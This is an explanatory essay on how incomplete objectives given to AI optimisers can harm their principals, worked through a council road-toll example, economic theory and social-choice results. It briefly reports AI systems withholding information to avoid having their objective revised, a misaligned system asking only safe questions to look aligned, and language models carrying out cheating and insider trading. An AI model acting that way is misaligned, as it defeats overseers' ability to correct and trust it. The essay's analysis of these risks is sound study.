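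The penalties that restrain human delegates mostly don't work on AI. Deferred pay, profit sharing and reputation, which *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists among the usual remedies, all depend on the delegate wanting future income. A designer could build a program that cares about its own resources, but *Governing AI Agents* cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. Better incentives also wouldn't fix incompetence, such as when a customer-service program misstates the refund policy. The council can still use pay to influence the vendor, for instance by withholding part of the fee until it has a year of air-quality data.

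Monitoring carries over better, because a program can log every toll along with the data behind it. But someone must still judge whether the tolls were good, and the council brought in the optimiser because its staff couldn't price the roads as well. *Governing AI Agents* cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the circularity of asking people to monitor systems built to outperform them. A second AI system could keep up with the first, but it might fail in the same ways.

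One result about incentive pay applies to machines. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong rewards for a task that is easy to measure can draw effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* suggests that, similarly, AI designers may do better to reward a measurable aim weakly, or not at all, when they can't reward the others. Washington's 45 mph target for express lanes has a similar effect, because an optimiser that only has to meet the target gains nothing by raising speeds to 60 mph.

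### What an optimiser does to an omitted aim

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out how much damage an omission can do. They describe the world by a list of attributes, such as speed and air quality, each with a lowest possible level. The principal's value rises with every attribute, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising forever. The delegate's objective covers only some of the attributes, and the delegate keeps changing the world until its score is as high as possible.

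A two-attribute version of the toll example shows the pattern. Let the council's value be

value = √speed + √air quality

with speed and air quality adding up to at most 100. Because of the square roots, each extra point of either one is worth less than the point before. Both start at 30, which leaves 40 points of capacity unused. The council tells the optimiser to maximise speed and says nothing about air quality.

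| Stage | Speed | Air quality | Value to the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 10.95 |
| Spare capacity used up | 70 | 30 | 13.84 |
| Air quality falling | 90 | 10 | 12.65 |
| Air quality nearly gone | 99 | 1 | 10.95 |
| Highest speed | 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

The optimiser first uses the spare capacity, which raises the council's value by 26 percent. After that, it can increase speed only by reducing air quality. Doing so always improves its score, so it stops only when air quality reaches its floor. The council finishes worse off than it started, although a split of 50 and 50 would have given it a value of 14.14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in general, if the process settles down at all, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level.

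The council's value stays above its starting level until speed reaches about 99. If the council stopped a trial when speed reached 90, it would correctly conclude that delegating had helped so far. Trial-and-error methods for deciding when to delegate learn from such results, so they could lead the council to hand over more authority just before delegation left it worse off than at the start.

The main theorem says when the damage has no limit. Pick any level of value u, however low. An optimiser that pursues any fixed, incomplete objective will eventually push the principal below u, whatever search method it uses, if two conditions hold:

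- The feasible states worth at least u form a compact set, for every u. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough, where "low enough" depends on u.

Diminishing returns usually ensure that the compactness condition holds. It would fail if the council's value were simply speed plus air quality and if either could fall without limit. Once the spare capacity was gone, swapping a point of air quality for a point of speed would leave the value at 100, so the optimiser could keep swapping forever without doing harm. The theorem holds in both directions, so wherever compactness fails, an optimiser could pursue at least one incomplete objective to the end without forcing the principal's value down permanently.

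In the square-root example, air quality can't drop below 0, so the council can lose at most about one point. If the example used logarithms instead, the value would fall without limit as air quality approached 0.

The theorem assumes that the delegate never stops optimising and that it can sacrifice every omitted attribute for a higher score. A toll program that can only set prices between $1 and $15 does not have that power. Aims also don't always compete. New York's charge, for example, raised traffic speeds without much effect on air quality either way. The theorem is a more serious warning about delegates with a wide reach and an objective that nobody revises.

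An objective can also fail because it includes too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses objectives that give a small reward for something that is only a means to the real goal. Suppose that reaching the goal earns a reward of 100 but commits the system to 99 further periods with no reward, for an average of 1 per period. If holding on to the means earns 5 per period, the system scores best by doing that and never reaching the goal, even though the reward for the goal is 20 times as large. A council that wanted toll revenue only to pay for buses could make this mistake by adding a small reward for revenue to the system's objective.

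### Limiting, revising and doubting the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider a delegate that must leave every omitted attribute unchanged. In the toll example, air quality then stays at 30 and the optimiser stops at a speed of 70. The council gets 13.84, close to the best possible, and any gain in the score is a real gain. But the system has to track air quality to hold it constant, and designers often omit an aim because they didn't think of it or couldn't measure it. Some researchers have tried penalising large changes to the world in general, but that again discourages the mover from breaking the vase when it should.

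The council could also keep revising the objective. In this version of the model, the principal checks the state of the world at regular intervals, then sets a new objective or switches the system off. Revision alone does not guarantee a benefit, because in the worst case the optimiser ruins the air for a tiny gain in speed before the first review. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the optimiser wastes nothing, so whatever it takes from an omitted attribute goes into its score. The principal can then always gain by naming the attributes that matter most to it at the margin.

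When speed is at 70 and air quality at 30, one more point of air quality is worth about 0.09 to the council and one more point of speed about 0.06. The council should therefore tell the optimiser to maximise air quality instead. The total value to the council then climbs to 14.14, when both reach 50. If nobody intervenes then, air quality keeps rising at the expense of speed, and once it passes 70 the council is worse off than before the revision. Revising the objective in this way works only if the optimiser changes the world slowly enough for people to react. A toll can change every five minutes, while the council may wait months for reliable air-quality figures.

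Combining the two remedies gives the strongest guarantee. The principal names the attributes it values most and least at the margin, freezes all the others, and repeats. If returns diminish in the right way, this converges on the best possible outcome. The combined method also has the practical difficulties of both remedies, and it fails if the system interferes with the revisions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* warns that an advanced system that predicts a rewrite of its objective could withhold information to preserve the original.

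Another proposal is to make the system uncertain about its objective. Suppose the designers program the optimiser to treat air quality as having a 50 percent chance of mattering as much as speed and a 50 percent chance of not mattering at all. To maximise expected value it would settle on 80 and 20, which is worth 13.42 to a council that does care about the air. It would also have a reason to ask. Without an answer its expected value is 11.18, and with one it is 12.07. (The same reasoning can give a system a reason to let people switch it off, as in a model called the off-switch game.)

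The benefit of uncertainty depends on the probability the optimiser assigns to each aim. If it assigns only a 10 percent chance that air quality matters, it keeps a single point of air quality and the council ends up roughly where it started. If nobody thought of air quality, the optimiser assigns it no probability, and uncertainty about the other aims does not protect it.

Uncertainty might also help people tell well-aligned systems from badly aligned ones. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* suggests treating a system's willingness to seek human input as a sign of alignment, because a badly aligned system has more to lose from being corrected. But such a system could still ask many questions by choosing only those where it already agreed with its principal, so counting questions would not be enough.

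### Principals who would rather not say

All of these remedies depend on the principal wanting to close the gap. Some principals may prefer to leave it open, because a vague objective lets them profit from conduct they would be embarrassed to request. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the first two main studies, American participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting all sixes paid 60 cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to do it.

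Participants instructed the program in one of three ways. With explicit rules, they chose the number to report for each possible roll. With training data, they picked one of three sets of example reports, which showed honesty, some cheating or constant cheating. With a goal, they set a seven-step dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The first study had 597 participants, and those in the three program groups had to delegate. The second had 801, and delegation was optional. About half of those with the option delegated, and the table counts only them and the people who had to report for themselves.

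| How participants reported | Number in study 1 | Number in study 2 | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 152 | 205 | 95% |
| Program with explicit rules | 142 | 104 | about 75% |
| Program with training data | 150 | 103 | about 50% |
| Program with a goal dial | 153 | 99 | about 15% |

Some of the drop could come from the way the researchers counted honesty. Only one of the seven dial settings counted as honest, so people turning the dial at random would have been rated honest 14 percent of the time. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported rolls instead, and changing the labels on the dial made no real difference. Vagueness can't fully explain the drop, because honesty also fell, by 20 points, when people wrote explicit rules, even though writing a rule that turns every two into a six is as explicit as lying in person. The researchers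 had not expected this result.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, both for a human delegate and for an AI system. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of delegate. Köbis and colleagues then gave the instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4, and later tested three more language models. A fourth study repeated the design with earnings that participants had to declare for a 35 percent tax, which went to the Red Cross. Participants asked machines to declare 82.9 percent of the income, slightly less than the 85.0 percent they asked humans to declare.

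People and language models differed much more as delegates. Across the two tasks, people carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95 percent in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the tax task. A principal who asks a person to cheat often gets an honest report anyway, and this safeguard is weaker when the delegate is a machine.

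The researchers also tried to fill the gap with written warnings. In the die-roll task, a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity was enough for GPT-4, but the three newer models still mostly cheated. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instruction, worked on all four. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that appeals to shared norms will cover what an objective leaves out, because a ban on a particular act helps only if someone has foreseen that act. Milder warnings worked better in the tax task, where most models became mainly honest if the warning came at the end of the instruction, perhaps because their training had covered the norms of paying tax. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the compliance rates may not hold for current systems.

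Köbis and colleagues point to commercial software that met its objective in ways its customers or the public would have rejected. Ride-hailing algorithms tasked with maximising profit urged drivers to relocate to create artificial surge prices. A rental-pricing algorithm, marketed for seizing every opportunity to raise the price, engaged in unlawful price fixing. A review-writing tool turned users' vague guidance into specific but false claims. They also cite an experiment in which profit-seeking language models turned to insider trading without being instructed to.

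Other experiments on how delegation affects people have had more mixed results. Human delegates can serve the same purpose as machines. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes work by Hamman and colleagues in which principals tended to pick whichever person would give the least to others. But the same paper finds that delegating to programs made people more cooperative in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people were about as generous to someone who had chosen to let a language model decide as to someone for whom the model had taken over at random. Neither study gave people a dial marked "profit", and the effect that Köbis and colleagues found may depend on such a design.

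They recommend letting people choose not to delegate, or making that the default, and avoiding controls that let people claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. In both the die-roll and the tax study, 74 percent of participants said afterwards that they would rather do the task themselves next time. For the council, this advice suggests using a written score rather than asking a vendor in general terms to "improve revenue", because a councillor who gives poor drivers zero weight in a published formula has to defend that choice.

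## Who should set the objective?

Once a council publishes its formula, residents can see how much weight it gives to poor drivers, and they may well ask who chose that weight. The usual answer, which the Asilomar principle also gives, is that people choose the goals and machines choose how to pursue them. Governments have divided decisions with central banks in a similar way for decades, and that experience offers some test of the answer.

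### Goals and instruments

Many central banks set interest rates without asking a minister. Debelle and Fischer (1994), in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, distinguish two kinds of independence. A bank with goal independence sets the final goals of monetary policy, so it could decide that steady output matters more than steady prices. A bank with instrument independence chooses how to reach its goals. When they wrote, New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because its contract with the government spelled out the goals. The US Federal Reserve had instrument independence and, because its legal mandate was vague, considerable goal independence too. A bank under orders to make the money supply grow at a fixed rate would have neither.

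Washington's legislature sets the target speed for the state's toll algorithm, much as New Zealand's government sets the inflation target for its central bank. An assistant told to deliver "good traffic" has goal independence, even if nobody meant to grant it, because it has to decide what good traffic is.

Debelle and Fischer think that central banks should choose their instruments but not their goals. Bringing inflation down usually reduces output for a while, and doing it faster reduces output more, so someone has to decide how much output to give up for lower inflation. They argue that a bank isolated from political pressure should not make that choice. In the first half of the 1980s, Germany, whose central bank did not answer to the legislature, lost output worth about 3.6 percent of GDP for each percentage point by which inflation fell. The United States, where the Federal Reserve answered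 to Congress, lost about 1.8 percent.

Two countries are weak evidence, and Debelle and Fischer admit that their wider regressions found no evidence that independence makes output grow more slowly or vary more. Their evidence for the division of labour is somewhat better. Across 17 industrialised countries, inflation was lower where the law required the bank to pursue monetary stability and where the bank controlled its own instruments. Rules about who appoints the governor made no clear difference. But public aversion to inflation might explain both the laws and the low inflation.

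### Giving the delegate different weights on purpose

In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff showed that it can be a mistake for people to set an objective that matches exactly what they want. A government can raise output for a while by creating more inflation than workers expected when they agreed their wages. Workers learn to expect this and ask for higher wages, so the country gets the inflation without the extra output. Rogoff's remedy was a "conservative" central banker, who dislikes inflation more than the public does.

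A small model shows why this works. Let π be inflation and y the gap between output and its normal level, both in percent. The public wants no inflation and output 2 percent above normal, so its loss is

π² + (y − 2)², where y = π − πᵉ + e.

Here πᵉ is the inflation that workers expect and e is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The banker sees the shock before acting and minimises π² + λ(y − 2)², where λ is the weight the banker puts on output. Average inflation is then 2λ.

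| Banker's objective | Average inflation | Public's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The public's own weights (λ = 1) | 2% | 10.0 |
| Conservative (λ = 1/3) | 0.7% | 6.9 |
| Inflation only (λ = 0) | 0% | 8.0 |
| The public's own weights, plus a penalty of 4π | 0% | 6.0 |

The public does worst with a banker who shares its objective exactly. A banker who cares only about inflation is better, but does nothing to soften shocks to output, so a moderately conservative banker is better still. In the last row, the banker keeps the public's weights but faces a penalty proportional to inflation, which removes the temptation to inflate without weakening the response to shocks. Debelle and Fischer credit this idea to Carl Walsh and to Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini.

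Few governments would write a penalty into a central banker's pay, but a programmer can easily add one to an optimiser's score. Suppose a council promises high tolls so that commuters will sell their cars and rely on the bus. Once they have, the council could win votes by cutting tolls, and commuters who foresee this will keep their cars. Adding a penalty for sudden cuts to the score makes the promise more believable, provided the council can't quietly edit the score. But somebody still has to know what the public wants in order to choose the right penalty.

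### What elected bodies may hand over

Alesina and Tabellini (2007), in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, ask which tasks should go to officials and which to politicians. In their model, results depend on effort and ability. Officials want to look as able as possible to their peers and future employers, while politicians only need to do well enough to win the next election. When ability varies widely, good results are a better sign of talent, so officials try harder. Politicians try less hard because their re-election depends more on luck. Under the model, officials are therefore better suited to difficult technical tasks.

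The answer is less clear when the task is to divide money. With three voters, a politician needs only two votes, so he gives half to each of two voters and nothing to the third. An official with orders to be fair gives each voter a third, and cautious voters prefer that. But if nobody can write down what "fair" means, or voters can't trust the official to follow it, they may prefer the politician, who at least has to please a majority. Politicians always want to keep the task, because handing out money helps them stay in office. Alesina and Tabellini cite a study of India, where an independent commission that shared out revenue by preset criteria, such as poverty, kept closer to fairness goals than a commission that included politicians.

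Votes and career prospects don't motivate a pricing program, so the argument about effort applies at most to its vendor. The argument about instructions applies more directly and even supports using machines, since a program can apply an agreed rule for dividing money impartially. The difficult part is agreeing on the rule. In an earlier draft of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2003) would leave a task with politicians if it sets large groups of voters against each other, if the losers need compensation, or if the public may change its mind.

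Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, that expertise alone can't justify giving an independent agency the power to decide, because the experts could publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. A better reason, he says, is that politicians have trouble keeping certain promises, such as low inflation, and an agency that doesn't face elections can keep them. By this reasoning, better forecasts alone justify using an optimiser only for advice. Tucker's argument is weaker for decisions that politicians have no time to make, such as setting a new toll every five minutes.

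*Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book in The American Interest, lists five conditions he sets for delegating to such agencies. These conditions lead to different conclusions about Washington's express lanes and the imaginary council with its three aims.

| Tucker's condition | Washington's express lanes | The council's three aims |
|---|---|---|
| A clear goal that outsiders can monitor | Yes, 45 mph for 90% of peak hours | Only after someone fixes the weights |
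| Broad and lasting support for the goal | Probably for fast lanes, less so for $15 tolls | No, residents disagree about the burden on poor drivers |
| A promise that politicians may not keep | Perhaps, since voters dislike high tolls | Perhaps, for the same reason |
| Tools that people expect to work | Yes | Yes for speed, doubtful for air quality |
| No big choices about who gains and loses | Partly, since the toll limits restrict them | No, the weight on poor drivers is such a choice |

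These conditions suggest that the council could let an optimiser pursue a speed target but should set the weights itself. Tucker wrote the conditions for agencies that politicians can't easily overrule. A council that can change the program at short notice takes less risk, so it could reasonably apply them less strictly.

Some of Tucker's advice on how to delegate would also suit an optimiser. In his lecture *Unelected Power* (2018), he proposed that elected politicians decide in advance what an agency may do in an emergency that takes it to the edge of its powers. A council could decide now what the tolling program should do during a flood. Tucker also wants agencies to decide by committee vote, partly so that members can stop one another from substituting their own goals for the legislature's. This check would be missing if a single program made the decisions.

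### The weights are the policy

A council cannot neatly separate ends from means by settling its aims first and treating everything else as technical. Most people favour quick journeys, clean air and affordable travel, but they disagree about how much of one to give up for another. A council that lists these three aims and lets the optimiser's designers choose the weights has therefore handed over most of the policy. Tucker himself accepts that there is no neat line between politics and administration, and that only politics can settle what counts as political.

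Even a precise goal leaves room for political choices. Suppose two pricing plans would both keep the lanes at 45 mph, but one charges more for short trips and the other for long ones. Choosing between them determines whether city residents or suburban commuters pay more, even though it looks like a choice of means. Central banks have the same problem. *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* argues that monetary policy now affects the distribution of wealth and income so much that a ban on distributional choices would mean ending central bank independence, and that this would be just as bad as leaving those effects unchecked. One way to handle the problem is to cap tolls, which limits how much the optimiser can take from anyone even though its choices are not neutral.

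Taxation shows how much can depend on the formula. The best-known experiment, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), trained a simulated government to set income taxes. Four or ten simulated people gather materials, trade them and build houses to earn money. They differ in skill, and they want after-tax income but dislike work. The government, or "planner", sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every tax year and shares the revenue equally among them. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 days each.

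Both the people and the planner learn by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error that makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Training them together is difficult because each change in taxes changes which behaviour pays. Zheng and colleagues therefore staggered the learning:

1. The people start to learn without any cost of working. The researchers phase in that cost and then taxes, because early mistakes could otherwise be so expensive that the people stop trying things out.
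2. The first taxes are highly random, which teaches the people to respond to many different tax rates.
3. The planner then starts to learn. It can observe trades but not anyone's skill, and it gradually moves towards tax rates that score better on its objective.
4. The people adapt to the new rates, the planner adapts to their response, and so on. The training method rewards both sides for continuing to experiment, so that neither settles on a strategy too early.

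The researchers first tested the method in a simple economy where each person only chooses how much to work. It set nearly the same taxes as the economist Emmanuel Saez's well-known formula, which is optimal under those conditions. In a more complex simulation with trading and building, the planner did better than the Saez formula, even though the simulated people found ways to lower their tax bills. With four people in one of the layouts, it scored 12 percent higher than the formula when its objective was equality multiplied by productivity, and 8 percent higher when its objective was a weighted average of everyone's wellbeing.

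Both objectives contain political choices, although multiplying equality by productivity looks more neutral than the weighted average. The weighted average weights each person in inverse proportion to their income before tax, so someone who earns $20,000 counts four times as much as someone who earns $80,000.

Suppose that without taxes one person would earn $20,000 and another $80,000. At a flat tax rate t, each earns only a fraction 1 − t of that amount, and the government splits the revenue equally. Productivity, meaning total income in thousands of dollars, is 100(1 − t). Equality, on a scale from 0 (one person has everything) to 1 (both have the same), works out at 0.4 + 0.6t. The planner therefore maximises

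100(1 − t)(0.4 + 0.6t),

which is highest at t = 1/6, or about 17 percent. Squaring either factor gives it more weight and changes the answer.

| Objective | Best tax rate | Total income | Poorer person's final income | Richer person's final income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality × productivity² | 0% | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Equality × productivity | 17% | $83,300 | $20,800 | $62,500 |
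| Equality² × productivity | 44% | $55,600 | $18,500 | $37,000 |

All three rows are based on the same facts about how people respond to taxes. The 44 percent rate leaves even the poorer person with less money than they would have with no tax, although both people work much less. As with the tolls, better forecasts would not show which row to choose.

Zheng and colleagues warned that their results were not meant to be applied to any real economy, because the simulation leaves out many of the opportunities, costs and decisions that real people face. They added that deciding when a simulation is realistic enough for policymaking would require widespread consultation.

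Later researchers used language models to make the simulated people more lifelike. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Karten and colleagues simulated up to 100 workers, with personas based on US census statistics, and had another language model propose changes to the federal tax brackets. The resulting taxes again produced more total welfare than the Saez benchmark, and adding regular votes among the simulated workers improved the results further. Such votes might help a government predict what taxpayers would accept, but real taxpayers did not take part in them. The researchers still had to choose a measure of welfare.

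### Could the machine work out the objective itself?

Some philosophers and AI theorists think that people should not write the final objective, at least for a system far more capable than they are. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an alternative he calls indirect normativity, in which people specify a method for finding the right objective and the system carries it out. Bostrom argues that people have good reason to distrust their present values, because philosophers don't agree on any ethical theory and earlier generations confidently held moral views that now look terrible. Today's views probably contain serious mistakes too, and a powerful optimiser with those values could make the mistakes permanent. For example, a city that had fixed its road-pricing weights in 1955 might well have given no weight to clean air.

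The best-known method is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. The system would predict what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wish we were. It would act only where those predicted wishes agree. For the tolls, the system would estimate how much weight residents would give to low-income drivers if they understood who pays and had thought carefully about it.

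The proposal has the advantage of allowing for moral progress. It could also reduce the incentive to fight over who programs the system, because no group could write in its own values. People who disagree about tolls might still agree to be bound by what they would all want after learning the facts.

Critics reply that the method itself contains value judgements. Someone has to decide whose wishes count, including whether those of future generations and animals do, and which changes to a person are improvements rather than replacements of that person's values. For example, a resident might care more about the poor after a year of study but less after a year as a landlord. Supporters can answer that choosing a method leaves far fewer questions to settle than writing down a complete set of values. This is plausible, but small differences in the method could still lead to very different tolls.

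People may also still disagree no matter how much they know. If their predicted wishes conflict on most political questions, the system would have little to act on, and the council would still have to pick a toll.

The answer would also be very hard to check. Nobody can observe what residents would want after years of ideal reflection, so it could be difficult to catch a system that got this wrong, or that pursued something else and presented it as their considered wish. Residents would need something close to the total trust that Herrmann and colleagues require before a principal delegates every decision. Yudkowsky himself later wrote that coherent extrapolated volition was too complicated to be the goal of the first advanced AI system. Even if a system correctly worked out what residents would want, it would not obviously gain the right to impose it on them.

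A council could use part of the idea without these risks by asking the system to predict how residents' views would change if they had better information. It could then publish the prediction and see whether residents agree once they have that information.

### Serving the operator and serving everyone else

Coherent extrapolated volition is meant to serve all of humanity, but most AI systems serve whoever runs them. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) therefore distinguishes two kinds of alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of how this affects other people. It is socially aligned if it pursues the broader goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

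Two of their examples show the difference between direct and social alignment. Ted wants a hiring program without racial bias, so he removes race from its training data. The program picks up the bias anyway from names, addresses and schools. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted does not get what he wants. Mark builds a program to keep people engaged on a social network, learns that it is increasing political polarisation, and leaves it running. The program does what Mark wants, so this is a failure of social alignment.

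Korinek and Balwit describe three steps where direct alignment can go wrong. The operator has to work out its own goals, convey them to the system, and get the system to turn them into the right actions. Better engineering can help with all three, but it would not have solved the problem with Mark's program, because Mark did not want to change it. Social alignment also needs rules that bind the operator.

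An elected council can be in Mark's position. Suppose its optimiser has exactly the right weights for the city's residents, but its tolls push lorries onto the roads of the next town. People there breathe the fumes but can't vote for the council. Improving the optimiser wouldn't help them, because it is already doing what the council asked. A regional authority could set the objective for both places, or a law could make the city pay for the damage.

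Korinek and Balwit accept that nobody can fully achieve social alignment in practice, and suggest working with a partial ranking of outcomes. For example, nearly everyone would agree that a plan that slows all traffic and dirties the air is worse than the current one, even if they can't agree on the best plan. A partial ranking can rule out bad tolls, but it can't settle the choice between a $4 toll and a $9 toll when each is better for some residents. That choice requires combining conflicting preferences into a single score, which is itself difficult.

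### Who has to authorise a trade-off

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) addresses this question for American government agencies. He sorts their decisions by how much they depend on rules, technical knowledge and values. Some decisions apply fairly definite rules to individual cases, such as whether a driver qualifies for a refund. Others turn complex evidence into general rules, such as an air-quality standard. The third group consists of prominent choices on which reasonable people disagree even when they accept the same science, such as how much economic production to give up for lower emissions. The choice of how much weight to give poor drivers belongs in this third group.

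Caputo expects AI to improve decisions on individual cases considerably and to make technical rulemaking easier to check. But he argues that value-laden trade-offs need democratic authorisation, which no technical system can supply, however capable. He warns of "value laundering", in which officials present a contestable judgement as the neutral output of a machine. For example, a council that says the algorithm chose a $9 toll hides that someone chose a w₃ below 1.

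Elected bodies often avoid deciding how to weigh competing goals. Tucker collects examples of vague American mandates, including one that requires energy regulators to keep charges "just and reasonable". Human officials can settle the meaning of such a phrase case by case over decades. An optimiser needs weights from the start, and if the legislature doesn't set them, an engineer or the system's training will.

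Caputo would require agencies to identify the value judgements in an AI system, such as how much weight each factor gets and what error rate is acceptable, and to explain in the official record how they settled them. This would make it harder to present value judgements as technical choices, but recording an engineer's choice doesn't make it democratic. Caputo says that review of an agency's procedures can't replace authorisation by Congress, and that Congress often can't or won't give it.

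Formal public procedures can also be slow. Caputo describes a recent revision of the American standard for fine particles in the air that took three years to change one number and drew 700,000 comments. A council can't do that for every setting in a pricing program, but it could ask its staff to test which weights change who pays, and reserve full debate and a vote for those few.

For value-laden choices, Caputo wants AI to lay out the trade-offs and identify who would win and lose under each option. In the original toll example, the optimiser could show councillors how the $4 and $9 tolls would each affect travel time, air quality and poor drivers. If they vote for $4, they have in effect set w₃ above 1 without discussing a number that means little to most people. The program can then apply that judgement hour by hour. Whoever selects the options can still steer the vote, and Caputo warns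 that AI could manipulate a debate by how it frames the choice. Councillors should therefore be able to ask about a $6 toll even if the optimiser never suggested one.

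## Can one optimiser serve many people who disagree?

When councillors vote for a $4 toll, the optimiser applies their choice to the whole city, including residents who wanted $9. The optimiser needs a single score, so somebody has to combine the residents' conflicting wishes into that score. Economists have proved two theorems about how far this is possible.

### What the theorems allow

John Harsanyi's theorem concerns people who want different things but agree about the facts. It assumes that each of them judges a risky plan by its expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It also assumes that they all agree on those probabilities. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, state the result for an AI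 system with two principals. If the system's plan is Pareto-optimal, it maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities,

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂.

The theorem supports the kind of formula the council uses but does not determine the weights. Suppose Ann, who is often late for work, values the $4 toll at 6 and the $9 toll at 10. Ben, who is short of money, values them at 8 and 3. Both tolls are Pareto-optimal, and the $9 toll scores higher only if Ann gets more than 5/9 of the weight.

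Even if Ann and Ben get equal weights, somebody has to judge how Ann's gain compares with Ben's loss, because utility has no natural unit. On the numbers above, the $4 toll scores 14 in total and the $9 toll scores 13. Halving both of Ben's numbers would leave his preferences unchanged, but the totals would become 10 and 11.5, so the $9 toll would win.

A council could avoid that comparison by asking residents only to rank the plans. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 what this costs. He asked for a method of combining rankings that meets four conditions:

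- It works whatever rankings people submit.
- It produces a complete collective ranking with no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one plan to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two plans depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more plans, the only methods that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) explains that the usual response is to relax the last condition. Many voting methods do so, and they can give different results. The table adapts an example from the paper to 23 residents who rank a flat daily charge, a rush-hour charge and a charge per mile.

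| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Flat | Rush-hour | Per mile |
| 4 | Flat | Per mile | Rush-hour |
| 9 | Rush-hour | Per mile | Flat |
| 4 | Per mile | Flat | Rush-hour |
| 2 | Per mile | Rush-hour | Flat |

The Borda count gives a plan two points for each first place and one for each second place. The per-mile charge wins with 25 points, ahead of the rush-hour charge with 24 and the flat charge with 20. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the per-mile charge, which has the fewest first places, and the flat charge then beats the rush-hour charge by 12 to 11.

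A third method, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. Here the results form a cycle: flat beats rush-hour by 12 to 11, rush-hour beats per mile by 13 to 10, and per mile beats flat by 15 to 8. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest result, which makes the rush-hour charge the third different winner from the same ballots.

The Borda result also shows why Arrow's last condition is attractive. The per-mile charge ranks above the rush-hour charge, although most residents prefer the rush-hour charge. If the flat charge were removed, the order of the other two would reverse.

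Disagreement is easier to resolve when the only choice is the size of a toll. If every resident has a favourite toll and likes others less the further they are from it, the median favourite beats every other toll in a majority vote. Once plans also differ in who pays and when, there is generally no plan that beats all the others.

### When people also disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem no longer holds if the principals have different beliefs. Critch and Russell illustrate this with Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20, the whole cake at 30 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

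If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each person gets a utility of 20. If it promises the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, because each is 90% sure of being right and values the whole cake at 30. Both prefer the bet, but no robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can give both of them as much expected utility.

Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal system must judge each principal's interests using that principal's own beliefs. It must also shift weight towards the principals whose predictions come true:

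new weight ∝ old weight × probability the principal gave to what happened.

Suppose two towns, North and South, share an optimiser that divides a road-repair budget, and they start with equal weights. North thinks there is a 0.9 probability that a new tram line will reduce traffic within a year, and South puts it at 0.3. If traffic falls, North's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and South's 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 0.75 and 0.25. If traffic doesn't fall, North's rescaled weight is 0.125 and South's is 0.875.

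If the towns value the budget as Alice and Bob value cake, a weight of 0.75 is enough to give North all of it, because 0.75 × 30 is more than the 20 from an even split. If traffic doesn't fall, South gets everything. Before the tram opens, North expects 27 and South expects 0.7 × 30, or 21. Both should sign, because each expects more than an even split would give them.

A year later traffic has fallen, and South gets nothing. South may no longer consent to the arrangement, though North can fairly reply that South knowingly accepted a bet it thought was favourable. South now has good reason to leave, and its residents still need their roads repaired. Critch and Russell acknowledge this problem when they apply their theorem to contracts, which work only if the parties are still willing to honour them after the bets are settled.

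The losses can also build up. If two more predictions with the same odds come true, North's weight rises to 96 percent and South's interests hardly count. Two companies might accept that risk, but it is much harder to defend among citizens. A resident who knew little about trams would lose influence over the roads, and so would a child who had made no prediction.

The towns could agree that neither weight will fall below 0.4. The optimiser would then always split the budget evenly. South estimates that it would give up an expected gain of only 1 for this protection.

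### An AI system that learned to win votes

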